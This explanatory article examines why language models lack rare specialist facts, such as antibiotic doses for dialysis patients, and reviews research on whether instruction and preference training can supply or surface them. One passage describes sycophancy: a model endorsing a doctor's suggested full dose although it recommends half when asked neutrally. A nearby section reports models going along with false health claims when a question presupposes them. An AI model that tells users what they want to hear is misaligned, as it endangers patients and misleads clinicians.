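# Missing expert knowledge in AI models and the limits of alignment training, with medicine as the main case

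## Missing knowledge and alignment training: what each is

A large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train the model on a very large collection of text, which supplies most of its factual information. They then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and behave as people want. Much of this later training is called alignment, and it changes a model's behaviour a great deal. It is much less clear whether it can also compensate for specialist facts that the earlier training left out.

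A doctor might ask a model how to dose an antibiotic that the hospital rarely needs, for a patient with a serious infection whose kidneys no longer work. Healthy kidneys remove many drugs from the blood, so an ordinary dose may build up to a toxic level in this patient, while a dose that is too low leaves the infection untreated. Dialysis complicates the calculation because it also removes some of the drug. The right dose may appear in a handful of journal articles and one reference table.

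*User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested the free versions of six chatbots on three cases close to this one between July and September 2025. The cases involved two common antibiotics, cefepime and meropenem, but unusual patients, including a two-year-old on high-flow continuous dialysis. The investigators, who included kidney specialists and pharmacists, had agreed beforehand on the doses that the literature supports. The chatbots' doses matched theirs 63% of the time on average, from 28% for Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians that cited medical literature in every answer. The study used only three cases, and stronger models have since come out. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche, 2026) examined a larger sample of 1,600 answers, given by older chatbots in October 2024, about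 the medicines of 100 elderly patients. For three of the four chatbots, answers were worse for patients with poorer kidney function, though the correlations were weak (about 0.2 to 0.4) and only eight patients had severely reduced function.

### How developers make a model

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the actual next token. Formally, training minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the whole collection. Nobody marks which sentences are true. If many documents give the same dose for dialysis patients, training raises the probability of that number in that setting, which stores something of the fact. The resulting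 model, called a base model, may well answer a question about a dose, but it may also continue with a second question, as an exam paper would.

In instruction tuning, developers collect example requests with good answers and continue the next-token training on those answers, so that the model learns to reply. This uses a tiny fraction of the text used in pretraining. *A Survey of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists 1.4 trillion tokens of pretraining for LLaMA, an early model, and 52,000 additional instruction examples for its offshoot Alpaca.

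In preference training, the model produces two or more answers to the same request and a rater picks the better one. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a separate reward model to predict the raters' choices, then adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Both methods learn from comparisons, so if both answers in a pair give the wrong dose, the rater's choice does not provide the right one.

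Alignment training usually means instruction tuning and preference training, which together are meant to shape a model's conduct. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with checked answers, which is mostly meant to improve ability. The model attempts a problem many times, and a checker rewards the attempts that reach the correct result. This works well for mathematics and programming because a program can do the checking.

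These stages overlap more than their names suggest. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported on its Alignment Science Blog that it had trained models on machine-written documents about the conduct it wants, in the style of ordinary pretraining text, and that this improved their behaviour. Some medical writers use the word alignment much more broadly. Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Healthcare Stakeholders*, count pretraining on medical articles as a way of aligning a model with doctors and patients. If alignment includes such pretraining, it supplies missing facts by definition, and there is no longer a question of whether it can.

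### Four causes of a wrong dose

The simplest cause is that the model does not have the figure. Perhaps the articles were not in the pretraining collection, or the dose appeared once among trillions of tokens and left no usable trace. This is a knowledge deficiency, meaning that the parameters do not hold the information in any recoverable form. The model can still produce a plausible number because it has seen thousands of doses. A plausible false statement presented as fact is called a hallucination. Developers can fix the deficiency by training the model on text that contains the information, or by retrieval, which means finding the relevant document when the question comes in and giving it to the model to read.

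*The Cost of Compression* (2026) distinguishes facts that a model's memory never covered from facts that it stored too coarsely to reproduce. The argument uses an idealised memory of B bits for M unrelated facts, each with K possible values. If the number of bits available per fact, B/M, is less than log₂K, some errors are unavoidable even on facts from the training data. For example, a dose with sixteen possible values needs four bits, so a model with only two bits for it will sometimes get it wrong. Real facts have patterns that save space (related drugs often have related doses), so the idealised case fits best where a figure follows no pattern.

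A model may also have stored the figure but fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models for the difference between missing facts and failed recall, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each model was given the original passage, cut off just before the fact. A fact counted as encoded if the model supplied it in more than half of its gradable attempts, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question placed after the passage. It counted as known only if the model also met the same threshold on four questions asked without the passage, two of which ran in reverse, from the answer back to the subject. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34% of them.

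Recall was worst for rare facts. The share of facts that Gemini 3 Pro had encoded fell only from 99.5% for the most visited Wikipedia pages to 94.5% for the least visited, while direct recall of the encoded facts fell from 84.6% to 63.3%. When the reasoning-trained models wrote out intermediate reasoning before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they had otherwise missed. So more reasoning or a different prompt can help models access latent knowledge of this kind, and alignment training might help too. It is unclear how much of this applies to drug doses. Developers are much more likely to include Wikipedia in training data than a specialist journal article that gives a dialysis dose, and Calderon and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for other collections of text.

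A model can also reason badly from sound facts. Hambrick and colleagues describe an answer from Claude about the two-year-old, who weighed 10 kg. It correctly converted the dialysis flow to about 1,390 millilitres an hour for a child of that size, and it used standard equations with a published model of how the body handles meropenem. It then recommended 320–400 mg a day without showing where the figure came from, and said this equals 13–17 mg per kilogram per hour, when it equals 1.3–1.7. The daily dose was at most half of what the literature supports, but anyone who set the pump by the hourly rate would have given several times too much. A calculator would have fixed the conversion, and reinforcement learning on calculations with checked answers might have too, but more facts about meropenem would not have.

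In the remaining case, the model can give the right dose but gives a different one to suit the user. Suppose the doctor writes, "I was going to give the full dose, that's fine here, isn't it?" and the model agrees, although it recommends half the dose when asked without the hint. Researchers call this sycophancy and have found it in medicine, where models go along with requests that rest on false claims. Correcting it doesn't require a document or calculator, because the fault lies in what training has rewarded. Alignment training is the obvious place to correct it.

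A wrong dose looks the same to the doctor whichever of these causes produced it. Claude's unexplained 320–400 mg, for example, might reflect a bad calculation or a failure to recall the dosing range. The causes can also combine. To tell them apart, one can repeat the question without the hint, allow more reasoning, provide the reference table and check whether the calculation is now correct, or supply the text that leads up to the figure. If one of these prompts reliably produces the right dose without containing it, the model very probably had that knowledge already. If none does, the knowledge may be missing, or nobody has yet found the prompt that works.

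Experiments on general trivia show that a wrong first answer can be a poor guide to what a model knows. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 questions that a base model had answered correctly and its instruction-tuned version had apparently got wrong. In 77% of them, a strict automatic comparison had rejected the answer for its wording or length. A prompt with four worked examples recovered 90% of the 300. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, counting only answers of two or more tokens, while a random first token lowered accuracy. The correct token carries information, so a corrected error doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact, but the models could also reach most of these answers through their own reasoning. This method would tell us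 little about whether a model knows a drug dose, because a dose is a short number and its first token may reveal most of it.

A cruder check is to ask the same question several times. When Hambrick and colleagues did this, the highest daily dose ChatGPT gave was on average 469% higher than its lowest, and the difference for OpenEvidence was 50%. Differences that large suggest that the models were not drawing on a single stored figure. Consistent answers are weaker evidence, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

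### Is ignorance a failure of alignment?

Alignment researchers disagree about whether a wrong answer given in ignorance is an alignment problem. Paul Christiano makes the best-known case that it isn't in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), where he calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. He compares it to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help and still misunderstands instructions or misses a side effect. Alignment, he writes, is about the assistant's motives, "not about their knowledge or ability". An assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is aligned if it bought them because it believed the person wanted apples. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), he used the more specific name "intent alignment" for the same idea.

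On this view, a model that tries to help the doctor without knowing the dose is a poor pharmacist but no less aligned. Christiano draws the line here because a wider definition would include problems that he thinks are less urgent and that probably need quite different techniques. The dose example supports his point about techniques, since a model that lacks the dose needs text that states it, and such text would not fix a bad motive. But he also calls a broader definition "defensible" and concedes that it is unclear how words like "motive" apply to an AI system.

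Developers separate missing knowledge from alignment differently in their own statements of how their models should behave. In *Claude’s Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, Askell and Carlsmith ask for a model that "acknowledges its own uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant" and does not convey more confidence than it has. They put this under honesty, and honesty under ethics. They also list limited knowledge as a source of unsafe behaviour, separate from harmful values. So they treat overconfidence as a matter of ethics and the lack of knowledge itself as a different problem. OpenAI's comparable document, the Model Spec, sets default behaviours for both honesty and factuality, according to Guo and Wolfe (2026) in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. The list of its rules in *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0* has separate entries for not lying, not being sycophantic and expressing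 uncertainty, the last of these only as a guideline.

The two positions are closer than they look, because a doctor who asks for a dose also wants to know if the answer is a guess, and an assistant that was really trying to do what the doctor wants would say so. Even on Christiano's definition, then, a confident guess can be a failure of alignment if the model has some way to distinguish guesses from facts. If it has none, the misplaced confidence is a failure of ability. The evidence suggests that models' calculations contain some of this information, which a model leaves out when it states every dose with the same confidence. Sok and colleagues measured how widely each model spread its probabilities over possible first tokens of an answer, and used that spread to separate right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the 16 models scored between about 0.6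 and 0.85.

Hambrick and colleagues' results also suggest that a model can acknowledge doubt more often without being more accurate about doses. Claude and Microsoft Copilot each agreed with the literature 69% of the time, but Claude acknowledged uncertainty about its ability to answer in all 18 of its responses and Copilot in only one. They were equally accurate by this measure, though Claude did far worse against LexiComp, a standard drug reference. A warning attached to every answer doesn't tell a doctor which doses are wrong. Calibration (a match between how sure the model sounds and how often it is right) would help, together with abstention (declining to answer) when the model has nothing to go on.

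Can alignment training supply a dose that pretraining left out? If not, can it train the model to answer "I don't know" when asked for that dose, while still giving the doses it has learned?

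## How specialist facts enter a model, and why some never do

Whether a model has learned a particular dose depends mostly on how often its pretraining text states that dose, and in how many different ways. Training on a single sentence changes the parameters only slightly, and training on later text changes them again, so a model usually retains a fact only if many sentences reinforce it.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people. A model could name someone's birthplace only if it had learned it, because nothing else in the text revealed it. The models first learned general statistics, such as which cities appear as birthplaces. Their accuracy on individuals then stayed near zero for a long period before they began to connect names with details. This period grew almost in proportion to the number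 of people. During it, the models were forming the attention patterns that carry information from a name to the place in the text where the model must give the answer. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had passed this stage, the delay disappeared.

Extra text about a few people shortened the flat period but left less text about everyone else, so the models learned about the others more slowly. As soon as the models had learned about some people, they also began to give wrong details about people who were not in their training text. They gave these details with too much confidence, though with less than they showed for familiar names.

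### Frequency

The classic evidence from real text is *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022). For trivia questions, such as where Dante was born, the researchers counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject and the answer (here, Dante and Florence). BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The counts are rough, because only a third of the 300 documents the researchers sampled and read contained enough information to answer the question.

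People who could read the background text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions are not inherently harder. The researchers also trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the relevant documents for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the training text. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on questions that had few, because the first model had already got most of those wrong.

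Kandpal and colleagues then extrapolated the trend across BLOOM models of different sizes and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That is over half a million times as many as the largest open models of 2026 have. They also argued that more web text wouldn't help much, because facts that are poorly covered in one dataset are mostly poorly covered in separately collected ones too.

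Kandpal and colleagues' estimate now looks too pessimistic, at least for facts on Wikipedia. The strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested had stored nearly all of even the rarer facts, and most of their errors were failures to recall a stored fact. The earlier estimate rests on closed-book questions, which a model answers without any documents. Accuracy on these questions can't separate missing facts from failed recall, so the models Kandpal and colleagues tested had probably stored some of the facts they seemed to lack. Smaller models do lack many of the facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that Calderon and colleagues could not find by any of their tests fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

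### Wording

A model may not be able to answer questions about a fact it has only seen repeated in the same words. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, with six details each, including a birth date, a university and an employer. They trained a model from scratch on the biographies, then trained it further on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested it on the other half. With one fixed biography per person, the model could recite the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five biographies per person, varied in wording and sentence order, it answered 96.6% correctly. Accuracy was 41% when only the wording varied and 70% when only the sentence order did. A model more than five times larger, which saw each person 1,350 times in a fixed wording, still failed on the test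 questions.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read details from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on biographies with fixed wording, a classifier could identify the employer only 2% of the time until just before the employer appeared. The model had linked the employer to the full sequence of earlier details, which a question giving only the person's name doesn't supply. When the training biographies had varied wording, the classifiers could read nearly every detail as soon as the name had appeared. A dose that exists only in one much-copied table might be stored in the same way as details from the fixed biographies, so a model could complete the table but not answer a doctor's question about the dose.

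The further training on questions closely resembles instruction tuning, and it did not enable the model to answer questions about facts it could recite. Accuracy was much higher, at 86.6%, when Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions into the original training, even with one biography per person. Including varied biographies of some people also improved answers about others who had only one. Real pretraining data contains questions and answers, and it covers some people many times, so large models are probably better at answering questions about memorized facts than the 9.7% suggests.

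Later work supports the main finding in ordinary pretrained models. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) added new facts to Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Training on one repeated statement for 192 steps instead of 24 did not help the model apply the fact or combine it with others, but training on 24 varied examples for 192 steps did. The test of training length was run only once. At a larger scale, *Recycling the Web* (2025) found that adding machine-rewritten versions of web pages to the originals worked better than training on twice as much original text, both on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and on average across 22 tasks. Those tasks measure more than factual knowledge, and rewriting may also improve text in other ways.

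Calderon and colleagues' results complicate this a little. Rewording a question made no significant difference to the models they tested, but reversing it did. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question ran in the same direction as the source text, and 74% when it ran the other way. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than forward ones, so the models could pick out answers that they failed to produce.

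### Medical text in open collections

Most developers do not publish their pretraining data, but a few large collections are open. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, searched three of them (Dolma, C4 and RedPajama) for medical abbreviations. They counted documents that contain both an abbreviation and its meaning, and used GPT-4o to check samples of up to 500 documents, since "CA" may mean cancer or California. They then asked models to expand the abbreviations in 5,887 snippets from clinical notes. The models tended to be more accurate on more frequent abbreviations, with a rank correlation of 0.56 to 0.72 depending on the model and the collection. This extends Kandpal and colleagues' finding to medicine, although Jia and colleagues did not retrain any models to test whether frequency caused the difference in accuracy.

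Research papers supplied the largest share of these documents, typically 46% for a given abbreviation, but the share varied greatly. Patient forums usually supplied 1–2%, yet they accounted for 61% of the documents for "Abx" (antibiotics). A developer who kept only peer-reviewed articles would therefore lose some ordinary clinical vocabulary.

Models also learn false claims from the same collections. Jia and colleagues looked at twelve disputed claims, including the claim that vaccines cause autism, and had GPT-4o judge whether documents supported or opposed each one. In Dolma, an estimated 46,000 documents supported the link between vaccines and autism, or 31% of those that either supported or opposed it. The share was 61% for the claim that fluoride causes cancer and 66% for the claim that magnets treat arthritis. None of the three models with open training data denied the fluoride claim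 or the magnet claim. The supporting documents came mostly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles.

The share of documents that supported a claim seemed to matter more than the number of documents. The share had a rank correlation of 0.28 with how strongly models endorsed the claim, against −0.20 for the number, but neither figure is reliable with only twelve claims. The wording of the question had a clearer effect. When four general models were asked if there was evidence for a claim, 85% of their answers denied it and 10% supported it. When the question assumed that the claim was true ("How does X cause Y?"), 54% denied it and 31% supported it. Many of these errors were therefore not due to missing knowledge, since the same models could reject the claim when asked directly.

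### Where specialist gaps come from

Rare conditions are the most obvious gap, because few people write about them. *Fact or Guesswork?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested older, mostly small models on 3,000 true-or-false statements from a large medical database. Accuracy was 95% for statements about proteins but only 41% for signs and symptoms, a category that included terms such as "swallow syncope" (fainting on swallowing). Categories with low accuracy tended to have terms that appear less often in PubMed, the main index of medical research. The link was loose, and rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the signs and symptoms also included asterixis, a flapping tremor of the hands that medical students learn as a sign of liver failure.

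Other knowledge is common in practice but rare on the public web. Doctors write patient records in a shorthand that seldom appears elsewhere, and privacy rules keep most records out of training data. Jia and colleagues found "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) 10,766 times in one hospital's discharge notes but in only about 12 documents in Dolma. Of the models they tested, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet could expand it. Across 100 abbreviations from those notes, frequency in the notes had almost no relation to frequency in Dolma (a correlation of 0.15). Models can learn the shorthand from hospital notes, since one model expanded 61% of the abbreviations before continued pretraining on such notes, including some from the same database, and 84% after.

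Paywalls have a similar effect that is harder to measure. Abstracts of medical articles are usually free, but the full text, where a dosing table is more likely to appear, often isn't. A model's training data may therefore include a study's conclusion many times but the dose hardly ever.

Local practice is another likely gap. Hospitals often set their own antibiotic policies to suit the resistant bacteria in their area, and may keep them on internal websites. Another possible example is the abbreviation "HKS", for a coordination test in which the patient slides a heel down the opposite shin. It appeared 6,457 times in Jia and colleagues' notes, which came from a single hospital, but in only one document in Dolma. Knowledge that exists mainly in a less-used language is also rare in training data. Few studies have measured these gaps. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey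 by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), describes models' persistent failures on cultural, domain-specific and time-dependent knowledge as "poorly characterized".

Guidelines also change after the training data end. Jia and colleagues found no mention of COVID in C4, which dates from before the pandemic, so a model trained only on C4 could not have learned about the disease. When a dose is revised, the error may be harder to notice. The old dose has appeared for years in articles, course notes and websites, so it may be far more common than the new one even in training data that include the revision.

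Finally, experts seldom write down some of what they know, such as how a seriously ill patient looks before the test results change. The methods above can't measure this gap because they start from documents. Kandpal and colleagues, for instance, discarded questions for which they found no relevant document.

### How much a model can store

A model also has limited room for facts. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on up to 20 million invented biographies and calculated the minimum number of bits each model must have stored to reproduce the details as accurately as it did. The limit was about 2 bits per parameter across many model sizes and designs. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the content of English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge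 Probes* (Li, 2026) cites another estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

At 2 bits per parameter, a million doses of four bits each would need only two million parameters. Even if recording the drug and patient for each dose took ten times as much space, the doses would fit easily into any large model. But models stored 2 bits per parameter only when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about half that at 100 appearances. Junk text reduced storage further. When training data contained seven parts junk to one part useful text, models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge at 100 appearances per fact, although the loss was only 1.3-fold at 1,000. Marking the useful text with a special token, as a website's name might mark its pages, reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold. Other text therefore interferes most with learning rare specialist facts, even when the model has ample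 total capacity.

Larger models narrow the gap partly because they can store more and partly because they need fewer repetitions to learn a fact. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes this pattern as consistent across earlier studies of memorisation. Jia and colleagues saw it in LLaMA, an early family of open models. The 7-billion-parameter version never correctly expanded "AMA" as "advanced maternal age", while the 65-billion-parameter version did so 94% of the time, although the collection contained only about 840 relevant documents.

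Li measured the effect of size by testing 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,311 questions ranging from easy to very obscure. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points of accuracy. Newer models were no better than older ones of the same size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy rose by 0.13 points a month after allowing for size, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Reasoning ability at a fixed size, however, has improved quickly. The questions covered topics such as founding dates and computer scientists' fields of research, not medicine. Li also counted refusals as wrong answers, so cautious models may know more than their scores show.

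The results are also early evidence of how much later training can add. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models, which Li assumes differ from the standard versions in later training and reasoning time. Three of the four Pro models scored only about one point higher than their standard versions, and the fourth scored 5.5 points higher. Across 30 pairs of models with and without extended reasoning, the reasoning models scored 2.3 points higher on average. The benefit was greatest on moderately hard questions and disappeared on the most obscure ones.

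## What instruction tuning does with facts the model does not know

Instruction tuning uses so little text that it seems an unlikely way to teach a model many facts. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a more general claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people. To test this, they trained a base model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 requests with carefully chosen answers, without preference training. Most of the examples came from online forums and how-to articles, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves.

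Crowd workers then compared the new model, LIMA, with others on 300 requests. They judged its answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and tended to prefer its answers to those from a version of the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples. LIMA could also hold a conversation, although its 1,000 examples included none, and adding 30 conversations made it much better at this. These results are good evidence that a base model needs little further training to become a usable assistant, but weaker evidence about knowledge, because people who compare two recipes or travel plans may not notice a factual error in either.

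In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) showed how misleading such comparisons can be. They tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked problems in school mathematics. On a test of similar problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged the answers using LIMA's instructions for raters, it preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84% of the time and the mathematics copy's less than 1% of the time.

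They also tuned models from three families on growing numbers of examples in mathematics, programming, instruction following and multi-step questions. Scores followed a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples, so each doubling of D multiplied the score by about the same factor. In mathematics and multi-step questions, formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples but reasoning errors kept falling, which suggests that the hypothesis describes style better than ability.

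Raghavendra and colleagues tested whether Llama 3 8B could learn new facts, using 100 news events that happened after its pretraining data ended. They trained the model to answer one question about each event, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. They then asked questions that combined the event with an older fact, such as who that artist's father is. The base model's score on the combined questions rose from 12% to 37%. The score of a version already trained on multi-step questions rose from 27% to 55%. Scores on the original questions were higher, at 65% and 81%, but the models had been trained on those exact questions.

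Instruction tuning can teach a model some facts that it can then use, although invented events remained a major cause of wrong answers. Next-word training on the event descriptions was less effective, at 16% and 39% on the combined questions. But that training made only three passes over the descriptions, and Allen-Zhu and Li's results on biographies suggest that a model needs to see a fact in several wordings.

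### Measuring how much a model has to learn

Part of the disagreement is about words, since the original hypothesis did not define "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restated it in terms of program length. They define the complexity of a task T at a target score δ as the length, in bits, of the shortest program P that reaches the score:

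C(T at δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

C(T at δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program when the program can also use a model with parameters θ. The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks are very complex without a pretrained model but need only a short program with one. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but the length of any working program is an upper limit.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues built such programs from prompts, from compressed training examples and from small sets of extra parameters. The three base models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on school mathematics unaided. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest, OLMo 3 32B, to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%.

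Reaching the best score sometimes took a far longer program. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, kept improving at mathematics until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. After the developers' own later training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made almost no difference to the two models tested. That training had included practice problems for the same tests, which may explain some of the effect. The results help to reconcile the two sides. A few hundred bytes can bring a model most of the way to its best score, as the LIMA result suggests, but the last gains may need much more training, as Raghavendra and colleagues found.

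The main tasks were mathematics, translation from English to French and instruction following, none of which depends much on rare facts. A test of drug doses would be different. Suppose a model has no trace of 10,000 doses, each with sixteen equally likely values. A program that gets them all right must contain at least 40,000 bits, four for each dose, because the model supplies none of the information. That is about nine times the length of the program that raised OLMo's mathematics score to 72.2%, but it is still only 5 kilobytes. A 151-kilobyte program would have room for about 300,000 such doses. A small amount of added information can therefore hold many specialist facts, and the question is whether instruction tuning can get them into the parameters without doing harm.

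Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, measured superficiality in another way, by changing only the output layer of base Llama 2 models, the last step before the model chooses a token, to imitate the aligned versions. On their tests, this removed all the unsafe and toxic answers that alignment had removed. It recovered on average 58% of the improvement in mathematics and 78% on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that this method produces neither short programs nor high scores, so it may understate how easily a base model can do these tasks.

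### Training on unknown facts

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of instruction tuning on missing facts. It used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and short questions drawn from the database Wikidata.

They first had to find out which questions the model could already answer correctly. They asked each question in ten prompts, each beginning with a different set of four worked examples. For each prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 more sampled with some randomness, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories.

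| Category | The base model's answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer right with every prompt | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer right with some prompts | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | Right only in some of the random samples | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
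| Unknown | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

A fact counts as "unknown" here if the model fails to give it in 170 attempts, although the model may still have stored it. The label held up fairly well, since the model never answered more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly, whatever the researchers trained it on.

The researchers then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and trained the model on each one for up to 50 passes. The test questions were about other facts, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining. A falling score meant the model was giving wrong answers more often, including to questions it could have answered before.

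The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. Test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes, when the model had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. By the fiftieth pass it answered every training question correctly, but its test accuracy had fallen. Removing the unknown examples before training made almost no difference to the peak but prevented most of the later decline, so these examples did harm only once the model had learned them.

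A simple regression described the pattern well, accounting for 86% of the variation in accuracy:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the whole training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown examples. In a set that is half known and half unknown, neither can exceed 0.5. The formula predicts a score of 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%, for a model that has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones. Once the model has learned the unknown ones as well, the predicted score falls by 8.3 × 0.5, or 4.15 points, to 36.4%. In the actual run, accuracy peaked at 43.0% and ended at 38.8%. Both predictions were about 2.4 points too low, but the actual drop of 4.2 points nearly matched the predicted one.

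The harm extended to kinds of fact that were not in the training set. On seven such kinds, the coefficients had the same signs but were smaller in magnitude (3.2 for known examples and −3.0 for unknown ones). Learning the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies it knew about.

The damage was greatest when every training example was unknown to the model. As the model learned these examples, its accuracy on highly known test questions fell from a peak of 95.6% to 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Before training, it had answered those questions correctly with every prompt.

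Gekhman and colleagues also found that training on maybe-known facts worked better than training on highly known ones, with a peak accuracy of 43.6% against 40.5% on all the test questions. Almost all of the gain came from better recall of other facts that the model half knew. Instruction tuning can therefore make stored facts easier to recall, as well as set the style of the answers.

The obvious remedies are to stop training early or to remove the unknown facts. Replacing their answers with "I don't know" also prevented the later fall in accuracy. The experiment used only one model, and the answers were a few words long. Each new fact appeared in only one question and answer, and seeing it worded in several ways might have helped the model to learn it.

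### The same problem in medical exam questions

Instruction tuning can do harm even with correct medical answers. In *Learning or Self-aligning?*, Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024) selected multiple-choice questions in medicine, history, engineering and law that a base model got wrong. They tuned one copy of the model on these questions with the correct answers, and another copy on the same questions with the model's own wrong answers. Both copies also received an explanation for each answer and an equal amount of general instruction data.

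The copy tuned on wrong answers did better in 45 of 48 comparisons, although some of the differences were tiny. The comparisons covered four models, the four fields and three test sets for each. For Llama 2 70B, the largest model, accuracy on new questions from the same medical exams was 46.0% after training on wrong answers and 42.5% after training on right ones. The best result, 48.0%, came from tuning on questions that the model could already answer.

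The wrong answers probably taught the model only how to respond, since they matched what it had already stored, while the correct ones also required it to change what it had stored. The result therefore doesn't show that false medical answers make good training data. When Ren and colleagues put the necessary information into the training question, much of the harm disappeared. Training could then teach the model to use a fact it had been given, rather than to produce answers it had no basis for.

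### What happens to the facts a model already has

Zucchet and colleagues tracked this loss step by step in the small models they had trained on invented biographies. When they went on to train a model on new people, its knowledge of the old ones collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. It began to learn about the new people with longer training. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Further training on some of the original people caused no such loss, so the damage came from the new facts rather than from further training itself.

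The study attributes part of the difficulty of teaching models about new people to the models' overconfident guesses about people outside their training text. Further training must first undo these guesses, which disturbs what the model has stored about other people. Mixing some of the old biographies into the new training reduced the final loss and helped the model recover, but did not prevent the initial collapse.

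Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested which mixtures of known and unknown facts reduce a model's accuracy most. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. They taught a model about 2,000 of them through continued pretraining and kept the other 1,000 unknown. They then trained it to answer questions about the known people, except that every question about one kind of fact, such as university, was about an unknown person. Accuracy on that kind of fact fell by more than half on a test that covered only the known people. Accuracy also fell on the other kinds of fact and on real questions from Wikidata.

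The number of unknown facts mattered less than whether any familiar facts of the same kind remained. When the researchers replaced only some of the universities, accuracy declined slowly until most were unknown. Even a few unknown universities did severe damage when no familiar ones remained. A hospital that tuned a model only on its own unpublished doses might therefore do more harm than one that mixed in doses the model already knew.

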